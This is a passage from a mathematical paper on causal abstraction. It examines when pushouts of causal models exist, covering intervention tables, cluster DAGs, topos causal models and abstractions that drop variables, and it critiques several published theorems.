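| Beckers and Halpern, τ- and strong abstraction | Deterministic SCMs with allowed interventions | τ on states | τ determines the matching | No, it is a function on states |
| Beckers and Halpern, constructive abstraction | The same | τ, split into one function per block | τ determines the matching | Only through τ, which does not place the variables it ignores |
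| Rischel, α-abstraction | Finite causal models | Relevant variables R, function a, one value function per coarse variable | Force matching blocks | Yes, in R and a |
| Causal spaces | States, a distribution and causal kernels | κ on states, ρ on components | Force all components that ρ sends into a coarse set | Yes, in ρ |
| Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi | Functors from a graph's category to probability tables | Describes single models | Cut boxes out of a diagram | Does not apply |
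| Otsuka and Saigo, Φ-abstraction | The same functors | Graph homomorphism φ and a natural transformation | Through the mechanisms | Yes, in φ, but merging variables is a problem |
| Englberger and Dhami | Functors from a graph's category to a Markov category | ι and τ, if they belong to the map | Diagrams that use each box at most once | Left open: ι records it, but the definition only says that ι exists |
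| Lorenz and Tull, constructive (downward) abstraction | Models with queries that force sets of variables | π on queries, τ on values | π sends coarse queries to detailed ones | Yes, in π |
| Lorenz and Tull, exact transformation (upward) | Models with a list of interventions | τ on inputs and outputs, ω on interventions | ω sends detailed interventions to coarse ones | No |

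## When does the pushout exist?

Sets always have pushouts. To find out which parts of a causal model can prevent pushouts from existing, we start with sets and add causal structure one piece at a time. Pushouts still exist after we add distributions and after we add mechanisms on a fixed graph, but they can fail to exist after we add an order on the interventions. Apart from one standard theorem, the proofs and examples in the first three subsections are our own.

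### Models as tables of interventions

Suppose a model is a set S of states, a set I of interventions, and a distribution P[i] on S for each intervention i. The interventions are labels, with no record of which variables they force. A map to another model, with distributions Q, consists of a function τ on states and a function ω on interventions such that Q[ω(i)] = τ(P[i]) for every i. Such a map is an exact transformation, except that the interventions have no order.

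Let the source (S, I, P) have a map (τ₁, ω₁) to the model (S₁, I₁, P₁) and a map (τ₂, ω₂) to the model (S₂, I₂, P₂). We build the pushout in three steps:

1. Take the pushout S* of the sets of states, with its maps q₁ from S₁ and q₂ from S₂.
2. Take the pushout I* of the sets of interventions.
3. Give each element of I* a distribution on S*. If the element comes from an intervention j in I₁, use q₁(P₁[j]). If it comes from an intervention k in I₂, use q₂(P₂[k]).

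The third step needs checking, because one element of I* may come from many interventions, which might call for different distributions. Recall that the elements of I* are the connected components of a graph that links ω₁(i) to ω₂(i) for each source intervention i. The two ends of such a link give

q₁(P₁[ω₁(i)]) = q₁(τ₁(P[i])) = q₂(τ₂(P[i])) = q₂(P₂[ω₂(i)]).

The first and last equalities hold because the two abstractions are consistent, and the middle one holds because the two routes from S to S* agree. So the distribution stays the same across every link, and therefore throughout a component.

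To prove the universal property, let T be any other common target. The pushouts of sets give exactly one compatible function u from S* to the states of T and exactly one compatible function v from I* to its interventions. We only have to check that the pair (u, v) is consistent. Take an element of I* that comes from j in I₁. The map from the first model to T is consistent, so T assigns the image of j the distribution P₁[j] coarsened along that map. On states, the map is q₁ followed by u, so this distribution is u(q₁(P₁[j])), as consistency requires. The same argument works for elements that come from I₂.

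For the lamp, the detailed model has 15 allowed interventions, the abstraction to (C, L) has nine, and the abstraction that keeps only the switches has five. The pushout of the two abstractions has the two states of C and three interventions, namely do(C=0), do(C=1) and doing nothing.

The general theorem behind this proof concerns comma categories. Given two functors F and G into the same category, an object of the comma category consists of an object A, an object B and an arrow from F(A) to G(B). Here A is the set of interventions, B is the set of states, F is the identity functor, and G takes B to the set of distributions on B. The theorem covers colimits, which include pushouts. By a lemma in *A compositional account of motifs, mechanisms, and dynamics in biochemical regulatory networks* (2023), if the categories containing the A's and the B's both have colimits of some shape and F preserves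 them, the comma category has them too, and they are computed separately on the A's and the B's. Our F preserves all colimits because it is the identity, and the theorem places no conditions on G. A version in *A Syntactic Approach to Ulmer's Bialgebras* (2026) adds that the colimit's arrow from F(A) to G(B) is unique, so there is only one consistent way to assign each element of the pushout of the intervention sets a distribution on the pushout of the state sets.

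*Operations on Metric Thickenings* (2021) also states the dual result, that pullbacks and other limits exist if G preserves them. Taking distributions does not preserve them. For example, two fair coins can be independent or always equal, so the distribution of each coin does not determine their joint distribution. Unlike a universal common coarsening, a universal common refinement therefore cannot be computed separately on states and interventions.

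This existence proof is easy because it works with tables of interventions, which need not be causal models in the usual sense. In the first section, we rejected the coarse variable D because two interventions that set it to 0 had different effects on the lamp. The coarse model is still acceptable as a table, since it keeps the two interventions as separate labels with separate distributions. We need mechanisms to require that any two interventions which set D to 0 have the same effect.

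### Merging values on a fixed graph

The models here share a fixed set of variables and an acyclic graph on them. Each model assigns every variable a finite set of values and a probability table given its parents. An abstraction may merge values of a variable into cells but may not merge or drop variables. It is sound if all the values in a cell have the same effect. More exactly, for every variable Y, if two settings p and p′ of its parents put each parent in the same cell, then every cell of Y must have the same probability given p as given p′.

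Under this condition, the coarse table for Y is well defined. Every intervention do(X=x) matches the coarse intervention that sets X to the cell containing x. Consistency holds for each table, so it holds for interventions on any number of variables.

Given two sound abstractions of one model, we form the finest common coarsening of each variable's two value partitions. We claim that the result is sound.

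Suppose p and p′ differ in one parent, whose two values the first abstraction merges. Each of the first abstraction's cells of Y then has the same probability given p as given p′. A cell of the common coarsening is a union of those cells, so it also has the same probability given either. The same holds if the second abstraction merges the two values. A chain of such merges connects any two values in a cell of the common coarsening. To get from p to p′, we move the first parent along its chain while holding the others fixed, then move the second parent, and so on. No step changes the probability of any cell of Y in the common coarsening.

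The universal property again follows from the one for sets. Given any other common coarsening, each variable has exactly one function from the new cells to that coarsening's values that is compatible with the maps. These functions carry the new tables to the other coarsening's tables, because we can compute both from any detailed setting of the parents.

For example, let X have four values, let Y be its binary effect, and let P(Y=1 | do(X)) be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 for X = 1, 2, 3 and 4. One sound abstraction merges 1 with 2, and another merges 2 with 3. Their pushout has the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4}, with effects 0.2 and 0.7. If the four values have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the cells have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

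The construction can also merge values whose effects look quite different at first. Let Y now have four values, a to d, with these probabilities:

| | Y = a | Y = b | Y = c | Y = d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| X = 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| X = 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| X = 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No two rows are equal. The first abstraction merges X = 1 with X = 2 and a with b, which is sound because the probabilities of a and b total 0.3 in both rows. The second merges X = 2 with X = 3 and b with c, whose probabilities total 0.4 in both rows. Neither abstraction could also merge X = 1 with X = 3, because those rows still differ after either grouping of Y. The pushout puts a, b and c in one cell, so only the probability of d matters. That probability is 0.4 for the first three values of X and 0.1 for the fourth.

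The proof assumes that every coarse value comes from at least one detailed value. Without this assumption, one coarse model could have an extra value of X and the other an extra value of Z, where X and Z are both parents of Y. The pushout would then need probabilities for Y when X and Z both take their extra values, which neither coarse model specifies.

In the previous section's terms, these models are functors from one graph's category to the category of probability tables, and the abstractions are natural transformations between them. Colimits of functors are often computed one object at a time, but here a functor must also send a pair of parents to a product, so we had to change the parents one by one.

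### What an order on interventions costs

Exact transformations also require a partial order on the interventions, usually inclusion. A partial order is antisymmetric, so two interventions that are each below the other must be equal. If we add this requirement to tables of interventions, pushouts can fail to exist.

Let the source have states 1 to 4 and interventions a, b, a′ and b′. Put a below b and b′ below a′, with no other relations. The distributions are as follows:

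| Intervention | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and a′ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b and b′ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Two abstractions each keep all four states. The first identifies b with b′, and the second identifies a with a′. Both are consistent because they identify only interventions with equal distributions. Both also have valid orders. In the first, a is below b = b′, which is below a′. In the second, b′ is below a = a′, which is below b.

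A common coarsening must identify a with a′ and b with b′. Then a ≤ b and b = b′ ≤ a′ = a, so a = b by antisymmetry.

The two distributions must now become equal as well, and that requires merging states. Let t be the map from the four states to those of a common coarsening. Intervention a puts half of the probability on t(1) and half on t(3), while b puts half on t(2) and half on t(4). These agree only if

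- t(1) = t(2) and t(3) = t(4), or
- t(1) = t(4) and t(2) = t(3).

So there are two most detailed common coarsenings. The first has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the second has {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and each has a single intervention that gives both cells probability 1/2. A pushout would have to map to both. But a pushout is itself a common coarsening, so it must merge 1 with 2 or 1 with 4. If it merges 1 with 2, it cannot map to the second coarsening, and if it merges 1 with 4, it cannot map to the first, so in either case no pushout exists.

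We chose these distributions by hand. In an SCM, they would have to come from one set of mechanisms, and an intervention that extends another would have to keep the values already forced. The example does not show whether a span of SCMs can fail in this way.

Pushouts exist again if we require only a preorder, in which two different interventions may each be below the other. We compute the states, interventions and distributions as before, and give I* the smallest preorder that contains the relations from both models. In the example, this produces four states and two interventions, a and b, each below the other but with different distributions. Whether this repair is satisfactory depends on what the order is for. If "below" means "forces fewer variables, or the same ones", it makes no sense for two different interventions each to be below the other.

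The comma-category theorem explains the difference. Its functor F now sends an ordered set of interventions to its underlying set, and it preserves pushouts for preorders but not for partial orders. In the example, the pushout of the two partially ordered sets has one element, while the pushout of their underlying sets has two. With partial orders, the pushout of the models still exists if the combined relations contain no cycles. It also exists if all the interventions in each cycle already have the same distribution on S*, because we can then merge them without changing the states.

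### Topos causal models

The strongest published claim about existence is in *Topos Causal Models* (Mahadevan, 2025), which proves that topos causal models form a topos and have all limits and colimits. A topos is a category that resembles the category of sets closely enough to have its own versions of subsets, function spaces and truth values. If topos causal models were causal models in the full sense, every span would have a pushout, which would settle the main question.

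The objects are triples ⟨U, V, F⟩, where F is a function from the values of the exogenous variables to those of the endogenous variables. For an SCM, F is the solution of the equations: given the noise, it returns the value of every variable. A map from F to another model F′ consists of a function h on noise values and a function g on endogenous values that make a square commute:

g ∘ F = F′ ∘ h.

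Mahadevan writes out the completeness proof for pullbacks. Given two models with maps to a third, we take the pullback of their sets of noise values and the pullback of their sets of endogenous values, which exist because these are plain sets. The universal property of the second pullback gives a function from the first to the second, and this function is the new model. Mahadevan describes the argument for pushouts as similar, and it is. We take the pushouts U* and V*, and send the class of a noise value u₁ from the first model to the class of F₁(u₁). This is well defined for the same reason that the distributions on I* were. The category is the comma category in which F and G are both identity functors, so the general theorem gives both limits and colimits.

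In the lamp example, the first abstraction has the noise values (U₁ or U₂, U₃) and the states (C, L). The second has the noise values (U₁, U₂) and the states (A, B). The pushout is again a sensible model, with a binary noise variable, a binary C, and the function that copies the noise value to C.

The theorem is therefore correct for the category it describes. The trouble is that an SCM contains more than the function F. Compare two models with one binary noise variable:

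| Model | Solution with no intervention | Solution under do(X=0) |
|---|---|---|
| X = U, Y = X | (U, U) | (0, 0) |
| X = U, Y = U | (U, U) | (0, U) |

Both models induce the function that sends U to (U, U), so as triples ⟨U, V, F⟩ they are the same object. But setting X to 0 makes Y equal 0 in the first model and does not affect Y in the second. A pushout computed from the function cannot depend on this difference, so we cannot use the pushout to determine what an intervention would do.

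### Are interventions submodels?

Mahadevan addresses this by representing interventions inside the topos. The effect of an action on a model is a submodel, which is a subobject, the categorical version of a subset. Here, a subobject is a pair of injective functions, i on noise values and j on endogenous values, that make the square commute.

Subobjects can pick out the states in which X = 0 together with noise values that lead to them. The topos then has three truth values for a noise value: it belongs to the submodel, it does not belong but leads to a state that does, or neither it nor the state it leads to belongs. This is a reasonable and rather elegant way to record which circumstances produce an event.

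However, an intervention changes what the circumstances produce. Sargsyan (2026), in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models*, checked much of the framework with a proof assistant and argued that the model after an intervention is not a subobject of the original. The two models have the same variables and noise and differ only in a mechanism. If i and j are identities, the square forces the mechanisms to be equal, so the intervention has changed nothing. If we restrict the model to the cases where X already has the desired value, we do get a subobject, but we have conditioned on X instead of forcing it. In the model X = U, Y = U, let U equal 1 with probability p. Then Y = 1 has probability p under do(X=1) and probability 1 given the observation X = 1. Sargsyan concludes that a subobject specifies the target of an intervention but not the operation.

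One might hope that less obvious injections would do better. We can test this on the two models in the table, and the results are odd:

- For X = U, Y = X, no injections work. After do(X=0), both noise values lead to the state (0, 0), but in the original model different noise values lead to different states.
- For X = U, Y = U, injections do exist. Keep U as it is and swap the states (0, 1) and (1, 1). The square commutes and both functions can be undone, so the model after do(X=0) is isomorphic to the model before it.

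In the second case, the submodel is the whole model, and forcing X looks the same as doing nothing. The swap was possible because V is a single set of states in this category, so a map can rearrange those states without regard to which coordinate is X.

The July 2026 revision of *Intuitionistic j-Do-Calculus in Topos Causal Models* (Mahadevan, 2026) now treats an intervention as replacing a mechanism or a probability table, and explicitly separates it from conditioning. This is the ordinary meaning of an intervention, but the 2025 completeness theorem does not cover models with replaceable mechanisms.

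### Computing colimits one mechanism at a time

Just before the completeness theorem, Mahadevan's 2025 paper suggests that we can instead compute the limit or colimit separately for each pair of corresponding local functions. In an SCM, each variable has a local function that takes the noise and the other variables as inputs. This approach is much closer to what causal abstraction needs. It distinguishes the two models above, because Y's local function depends on X in one and on U in the other, and it gives do(X=0) a clear meaning.

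We can build the pushout from the pushouts of the separate sets under the conditions of our second positive case. Suppose the models have the same variables, and each abstraction consists of a surjective function on noise values and a surjective function for each variable. Then the pushouts of the separate sets carry well-defined local functions. The proof is the one we gave for probability tables, with functions replacing the tables.

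It does not give all colimits, though. If we compute the disjoint union of two models one local function at a time, Y's function accepts inputs from either model but has no output for a noise value from the first combined with a value of X from the second. An SCM's local function must accept every combination of its inputs. The individual colimits exist as functions between sets, as Mahadevan says, but they do not always form a single model.

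### Functors into probability tables

The 2025 paper also extends the claim to causal Bayesian networks, which it treats as functors into FinStoch, the category of finite sets and probability tables. In Theorem 3, it asserts that the category of these functors is a category of topos causal models. Its proof sketch presents this as a special case of the theorem that presheaves form a topos. But presheaves are functors into the category of sets, not FinStoch, so the conclusion does not follow.

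The claim that these models form a topos is also false, as the simplest graph shows. With one variable and no arrows, a model is a finite set with a distribution, and a map is a function that carries one distribution to the other. Every topos has an initial object, which has exactly one map to each object. But if a model has a map to a fair coin, following that map with a swap of heads and tails gives a different one, so no model has exactly one map to the coin. If we allow random maps, the one-state model has exactly one map to and from every model. In a topos, that can happen only if all objects are isomorphic, and these models are not.

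A category can have pushouts without being a topos. In the second positive case, for example, pushouts exist on a fixed graph for abstractions that reach every coarse value.

The paper's appendix instead states the theorem in terms of presheaves over Bayesian networks, which form a topos, as presheaves on any small category do. But most presheaves on a category of models are not models. The presheaf category contains a copy of each model, but its formal pushouts need not agree with the real ones. Any map from a model M into the formal pushout of X and Y must come from a map from M to X or from M to Y. Consider the case where X and Y are finite, every map reaches all the states of its target, and the real pushout P has fewer states than either X or Y. If P were the formal pushout, its identity map would have to come from a map from P to X or Y. No such map exists, because P has too few states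 to reach all of theirs. The formal pushout is therefore a different object from P, and it does not tell us whether P exists.

In the slides for a 2025 talk, *Universal Causal Inference in a Topos of Sheaves*, Mahadevan states that every functor from a causal category to a category with all colimits factors uniquely through presheaves, and gives Prob, the category of probability spaces and measure-preserving maps, as an example of such a target. Mahadevan also states that Prob has colimits of all non-empty diagrams. However, two fair coins with no arrows between them form a non-empty diagram, and the argument about straight and crossed matchings in the first section proves that this diagram has no colimit.

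For finite probability spaces, the correct condition is that the diagram is connected, meaning that its arrows link all its objects, regardless of direction. A span is connected through its source, but the diagram of two separate coins is not. This condition again comes from the comma-category theorem. A probability space is a table with a single intervention, so F always returns the same one-element set. Merging copies of that set along a connected diagram leaves one element, but the disjoint union of two copies has two elements.

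The 2026 revision of the companion paper weakens several of these claims. According to its list of changes, Mahadevan has replaced an "arbitrary TCM cocompletion theorem" with the standard statement about presheaves. The paper also says that the topos axioms do not guarantee a suitable notion of probability inside a topos, and it assumes that one exists.

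## What changes when variables are merged or dropped?

In the previous section, abstractions that merged only values on a fixed graph always had a pushout. Merging variables also changes the graph. Two merges that each keep the graph acyclic can together create a cycle, and then no acyclic causal model has the merged blocks as its variables. A best common coarsening may still exist, but it is coarser than the one computed from the partitions alone, and it is no longer universal if the maps may also drop variables. Proofs and examples in this section are our own unless we name a source.

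### Cluster graphs

Partitioning the variables of an acyclic graph into blocks produces a quotient graph, which inherits its arrows from the members of the blocks. If the quotient has no cycles, researchers call it a cluster DAG (directed acyclic graph) and call the partition admissible. *GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) uses cluster DAGs to study groups of genes and notes two extremes. Putting every variable in its own cluster is admissible but abstracts nothing, and putting them all in one cluster leaves a single node with no arrows.

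For now, a coarse variable keeps all the values of its members, so the block {X, W} becomes one variable whose values are pairs (x, w). Forcing a coarse variable means forcing all its members at once. Madaleno, Misra and Markham (2026) adopt the same rule in *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*, so they don't have to choose a separate matching of interventions.

Under this rule, every admissible partition gives an interventionally consistent abstraction. The probability table for a block given its parent blocks is the product of its members' tables. Forcing the block removes those tables and leaves all other tables unchanged, which is what an intervention on the coarse model does.

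If the cluster graph implies that two blocks are independent given a third, then they are also independent given that third block in the detailed model. Madaleno, Misra and Markham prove this for acyclic graphs, and Wahl, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables*, prove a version that allows cycles and hidden common causes. Wahl and colleagues also show that the blocks may satisfy independences that the cluster graph does not imply.

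For example, suppose the detailed graph has two separate arrows, A → B and C → D. Grouping B with C gives the cluster graph A → BC → D, which contains a path from A to D, even though A has no effect on D and the two are independent. The abstraction is still consistent because the table for D depends only on the C part of BC. But someone who reads only the cluster graph could conclude that changing A would change D.

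Checking that a partition is admissible requires some knowledge of the arrows between the individual variables. The gene study notes that this is awkward in practice, because people often cluster variables to avoid learning those arrows.

### How merging creates a cycle

The simplest inadmissible merge combines the two ends of a chain u → v → w into one block but leaves out v. The block then has an arrow to v, and v has an arrow back to the block. Madaleno, Misra and Markham illustrate this with the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4. Merging 3 with 4 gives the acyclic graph 1 → 2 → 34, but merging 2 with 4 gives arrows in both directions between 24 and 3.

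On this chain, a partition is admissible exactly when each of its blocks is a run of consecutive variables. Each such partition corresponds to a choice of which of the three arrows to cut, so 2³ = 8 of the 15 partitions of the four variables are admissible.

A partition with only one block of more than one member is admissible exactly when no directed path leaves that block and later returns to it. If several blocks have more than one member, testing each block separately is not enough. In the graph with arrows A → B and C → D, we may group A with D, which gives C → AD → B, or B with C, which gives A → BC → D. If we do both, we get a cycle, because A → B becomes AD → BC and C → D becomes BC → AD.

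Our main example has overlapping blocks. Let X → Z → Y be a chain of binary variables, and let W be a fourth binary variable with no arrows to or from the others. X and W are fair coins, Z equals X with probability 0.9, and Y equals Z with probability 0.8. We write partitions with vertical bars, so XW | Z | Y groups X with W and leaves Z and Y separate.

- The partition XW | Z | Y has the quotient XW → Z → Y.
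- The partition X | Z | WY has the quotient X → Z → WY.

Both are acyclic, so both abstractions are sound. Their finest common coarsening has to group X with W and W with Y, so it is XWY | Z. Its quotient has an arrow from XWY to Z because of X → Z, and one from Z to XWY because of Z → Y.

We cannot remove this cycle by redrawing the coarse graph. In any acyclic model with two variables, at least one does not respond when we force the other, but here both respond. Z equals 1 with probability 0.9 when we force XWY to a state with X = 1, and with probability 0.1 when we force it to a state with X = 0. The Y part of XWY equals 1 with probability 0.8 when we force Z to 1, and with probability 0.2 when we force Z to 0.

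The result looks strange because W plays no causal role. XW | Z | Y treats W as part of the cause of Z, while X | Z | WY treats it as part of an effect of Z. Either grouping is harmless on its own because W is unrelated to the other variables. Combining them puts the cause X in the same group as the effect Y, since each is already grouped with W.

### Common refinements are always admissible

If P and Q are admissible partitions of an acyclic graph, their coarsest common refinement is also admissible. This refinement consists of all non-empty intersections of a block of P with a block of Q.

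Suppose the quotient by the common refinement of P and Q had a cycle. Each step of the cycle either stays in the same block of P or follows an arrow of P's quotient. If any step changed blocks, P's quotient would contain a cycle, which is impossible because P is admissible. So the whole cycle lies in one block of P and, by the same reasoning, in one block of Q. The intersection of those two blocks is a single node of the refinement's quotient, so there was no cycle.

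This is the main step in Madaleno, Misra and Markham's proof of their Theorem 3, that the admissible partitions of an acyclic graph form a lattice. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two members have a coarsest common refinement and a finest common coarsening inside the collection.

Common coarsenings exist because common refinements do. For any P and Q, at least one admissible partition is coarser than both, namely the partition with a single block. The coarsest common refinement of all such partitions is admissible by the argument above. It is still coarser than both P and Q, and it is finer than every other such partition, so it is the finest admissible common coarsening.

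Common refinements can arise when laboratories pool their experiments. Madaleno, Misra and Markham define a coarsening that puts two variables in the same block when they have the same ancestors among the variables that the experimenter can force, where a variable counts as its own ancestor. Suppose that, in our main example, one laboratory can force only Z and another can force only Y. The first laboratory gets the partition XW | ZY, because forcing Z affects only Z and Y. The second gets XZW | Y. If they pool their experiments, they get XW | Z | Y, which is the coarsest common refinement of the two partitions.

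This always happens when laboratories pool experiments of this kind, because two variables have the same ancestors in the pooled list exactly when they have the same ancestors in each separate list. By contrast, the finest common coarsening of the two laboratories' partitions has a single block, because the blocks ZY and XZW share Z.

### Common coarsenings may not be

Theorem 3 is stated more strongly than its proof supports. It describes the admissible partitions as a sublattice of the lattice of all partitions. A sublattice inherits both operations, so the finest common coarsening of two admissible partitions, computed among all partitions, must also be admissible. But XW | Z | Y and X | Z | WY are admissible, and their finest common coarsening, XWY | Z, is not. Of the 15 partitions of these four variables, 12 are admissible. The other three put X and Y together without Z: XWY | Z, XY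 | Z | W and XY | ZW.

The proof shows that the common refinement of any two admissible partitions is admissible and that there is a coarsest admissible partition. This correctly implies that the admissible partitions form a lattice. The proof then calls them a sublattice because they are a subset of all partitions with the same order. But even when such a subset is a lattice, two partitions can have a different finest common coarsening within it than among all partitions. A terminology error may have hidden this problem. The paper describes the join of two partitions as their "coarsest common coarsening", which is literally the one-block partition and is always admissible.

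In their later paper on models with cycles, Madaleno and colleagues give a more careful statement, crediting Proposition 24 of *Score-based learning of cluster DAGs from interventions* (Tedesco and Markham, 2026). The admissible partitions form a lattice with the same common refinements as in the lattice of all partitions, but the finest common coarsening of two admissible partitions may differ from the one in that larger lattice.

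The stronger wording does little harm to the original paper, although the distinction is essential for pushouts. The paper's search algorithm starts with all variables in one block and repeatedly splits blocks in two. The proof that it can reach every admissible partition does not require a finest common coarsening.

The four-variable chain that the paper uses as its example does form a sublattice. Blocks there are runs of consecutive variables, and the union of two overlapping runs is again a run, so combining two admissible partitions never produces a gap. The same is true of any acyclic graph with a directed path through every variable, whatever other arrows it has. Madaleno, Misra and Markham single out these graphs for a related reason. They show that the lattice can be distributive only if there is such a path. (The graph with two unconnected variables is a trivial exception.)

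In a distributive lattice, refining and coarsening follow a rule like the one for multiplying out brackets. Without that rule, the order of the two operations matters. For example, our main example has the admissible partitions XZ | W | Y, XW | Z | Y and ZW | X | Y. If we coarsen the last two together, we get XZW | Y, whose coarsest common refinement with XZ | W | Y is XZ | W | Y. If we instead refine XZ | W | Y with each of the others and then coarsen the results together, all four variables stay separate. Three analysts who want to combine their models would therefore have to agree on the order of these operations.

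### Contracting cycles

We can compute the finest admissible common coarsening without listing all the candidates:

1. Unite blocks of the two partitions that share a variable, and repeat until no two blocks overlap.
2. Form the quotient graph of the result.
3. Merge any blocks that lie on a common cycle.

Step 3 uses the strongly connected components of the quotient graph. Two nodes belong to the same component when directed paths lead from each to the other. Merging each component into one node gives the graph's condensation. Madaleno and colleagues prove that the condensation of any directed graph is its finest acyclic coarsening, and note that Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds the components in time proportional to the size of the graph.

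The proof has two parts. First, the condensation is acyclic, because a cycle through several components would give paths in both directions between all their members, so they would already be one component. Second, no acyclic coarsening can split a component, because if u and v have paths to each other but lie in different blocks, those paths give a cycle in the quotient.

The procedure works because every admissible common coarsening must merge overlapping blocks, as step 1 does. Every such coarsening is therefore an acyclic coarsening of the graph from step 2, and the condensation is the finest acyclic coarsening of that graph. One contraction is enough because the condensation has no cycles.

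The table shows the procedure on three graphs.

| Detailed graph | One abstraction groups | The other groups | After uniting blocks | After contracting cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y, with W separate | X with W | W with Y | XWY, Z | XZWY |
| U → X → Z → Y → V, with W separate | X with W | W with Y | U, XWY, Z, V | U, XZWY, V |
| A → B and C → D | A with D | B with C | AD, BC | ABCD |

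In our main example, all the variables collapse into one. In the longer chain, only X, Z, W and Y merge. The result is U → XZWY → V, which still represents the effect of U on the middle block and of the middle block on V. In the last graph, no blocks overlap, so step 1 unites nothing and the collapse comes entirely from step 3.

If abstractions may only group variables, this procedure produces the pushout. Every common coarsening corresponds to an admissible partition coarser than both given partitions, and the procedure produces the finest such partition. The map from this result to any other common coarsening is unique because each of its blocks lies inside exactly one block of the coarser partition.

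Pushouts of groupings always exist, but they may carry little causal information. The model with the single variable XZWY has all 16 states and their joint probabilities, but it only lets us force all four variables at once. Both original models can predict how X, W and Y jointly respond when we force Z, and how Z responds when we force X, W and Y together. Their pushout can make neither prediction, because an acyclic model cannot contain both.

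The procedure also applies when the detailed model itself has cycles. Madaleno and colleagues consider five variables with arrows 1 → 2 and 2 → 5 and a loop 2 → 3 → 4 → 2. An admissible partition has to keep 2, 3 and 4 together, so the finest one is 1 | 234 | 5. Only four of the 52 partitions of the five variables are admissible: this one, 1 | 2345, 1234 | 5 and the partition with one block. The partition 15 | 234 also keeps 2, 3 and 4 together, but it fails because arrows run from 1 into the loop and from the loop to 5, so merging 1 and 5 creates a cycle between the two blocks.

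### Allowing cycles in the coarse graph

Another response is to accept the cyclic quotient. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Devijver and colleagues, 2025) extends cluster graphs to arbitrary groupings of variables, including those whose quotients have cycles. The detailed graph is still acyclic, so a cycle between XWY and Z means only that some part of XWY affects Z and that Z affects some part of XWY.

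A more cautious option would allow only cycles that the detailed model already has. Madaleno and colleagues suggest a definition along these lines, in which a coarse graph may contain cycles but may not reverse a one-way causal relation or create a cycle between variables that did not already lie on one. They leave the structure of these coarsenings to future work. Their definition would exclude XWY | Z, because its cycle is new.

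The causal spaces described earlier do allow it, because the effects they list need not come from an acyclic graph. In our example, we can define a causal space with two components, XWY and Z, and copy from the detailed model the effects of forcing either one, both or neither. This space is the pushout of the two groupings. Any other common coarsening must assign X, W and Y to the same component, so its cluster assignment factors through this space in exactly one way. The states and the effects of forcing whole blocks are the same as in the detailed model, so consistency carries over.

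The same argument works for any two groupings of the components of a causal space. Their pushout is always the finest common coarsening of the partitions, with no contraction. However, a causal space has no mechanisms. It can record that forcing XWY changes Z and that forcing Z changes XWY, but it has no table for XWY or Z from which we could work out these effects.

### Dropping variables

From here on, we go back to acyclic models and let maps drop variables, as both Rischel's α-abstractions and Englberger and Dhami's framework allow.

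Allowing more maps allows more common coarsenings, and a universal one has to map to all of them. Consider our main example again. If a common coarsening keeps X, it has to keep W, because XW | Z | Y has a single variable for both. If it keeps W, it has to keep Y, because X | Z | WY has a single variable for those. The converse holds too, so a common coarsening keeps all of X, W and Y or none of them, and it has to put them in the same block. If we set aside the trivial model with no variables, there are three acyclic possibilities when all values are kept:

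- Z alone, a fair coin that we can force to either value
- XWY alone, with eight states, in which X and Y agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- XZWY, the single variable from the contraction procedure.

The model with XWY alone is acyclic because deleting Z removes the cycle. This model and the model with Z alone also satisfy Englberger and Dhami's condition for deleting variables, since no deleted variable has arrows to two others.

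None of the three is universal. XZWY does not map compatibly to "Z alone". We could read off the Z part of its state, but the resulting coarse variable would stand for all four detailed variables, so forcing it would mean forcing all four, whereas forcing Z in the model that keeps Z alone means forcing only Z.

A universal common coarsening would have to map to both "Z alone" and "XWY alone". Mapping to the first requires a variable that stands only for Z. Mapping to the second requires keeping X, W and Y with all their values, and we have seen that these must share a block. Its variables would therefore be exactly Z and XWY. We calculated above that each responds to the other, so no acyclic model fits and the pushout does not exist.

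This argument gives a general criterion for when the pushout exists if maps may drop variables. Let two abstractions group the variables of one model, without dropping any or merging values, and let J be the finest common coarsening of their partitions. The pushout exists exactly when J is sound, meaning that some acyclic model with the blocks of J as its variables is consistent with the detailed model. For each block of J, the model that keeps only that block is a common coarsening. A universal common coarsening must map to all of these one-variable models, so its variables must be the blocks of J with all their values. Conversely, if J is sound, the model on its blocks is the pushout, because every other common coarsening drops or groups whole blocks of J or merges their values. When J is not sound, contracting cycles still finds the finest admissible grouping, but that grouping lacks the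 universal property.

Requiring every detailed variable to belong to some block is not enough to keep the lattice, because a map that merges values can still effectively drop a variable. For example, let a coarse variable B stand for the block XWY but record only the values of X and W. The model B → Z is acyclic. It is also consistent, because forcing the block fixes X, the only variable Z depends on, and forcing Z does not change X or W. The model is also a common coarsening of our two abstractions.

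A universal common coarsening would have to map to B → Z, so it would need a variable for Z separate from the one for XWY. It would also have to map to XZWY, so it could not merge any values. The only candidate is again the cyclic one. The pushout we found by contracting cycles is therefore universal only among maps that group variables and do nothing else.

### Three independent bits

A pushout may not exist even when merging variables cannot create a cycle. Let X, W and Y be three independent fair bits with no arrows between them. One abstraction has the variables XW and Y, and the other has X and WY. Every grouping of these variables is admissible because there are no arrows to form a cycle. Whether the pushout exists depends on when we count two maps as equal.

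First, suppose a map is only a function on states that reaches every coarse state, as in Beckers and Halpern's τ-abstractions. As before, a detailed intervention matches a coarse one if the map sends the states that agree with the detailed intervention exactly onto those that agree with the coarse one. Every coarse intervention needs at least one match, but detailed interventions without a match don't constrain the map.

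One common coarsening keeps X and Y as separate variables and forgets W, so it sends (x, w, y) to (x, y). We reach it from the model with XW and Y by keeping only the X part of XW, and from the model with X and WY by keeping only the Y part of WY. Both routes from the detailed model give the same function, and they are consistent because the bits are independent. Another common coarsening has a single variable, XWY, with all eight states.

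A universal common coarsening would have to map to both. Since XWY keeps all eight states distinct, the universal model would have to do so too. Each of its interventions would also need a match in both of the models we started from. We can list the sets of states that those models can force:

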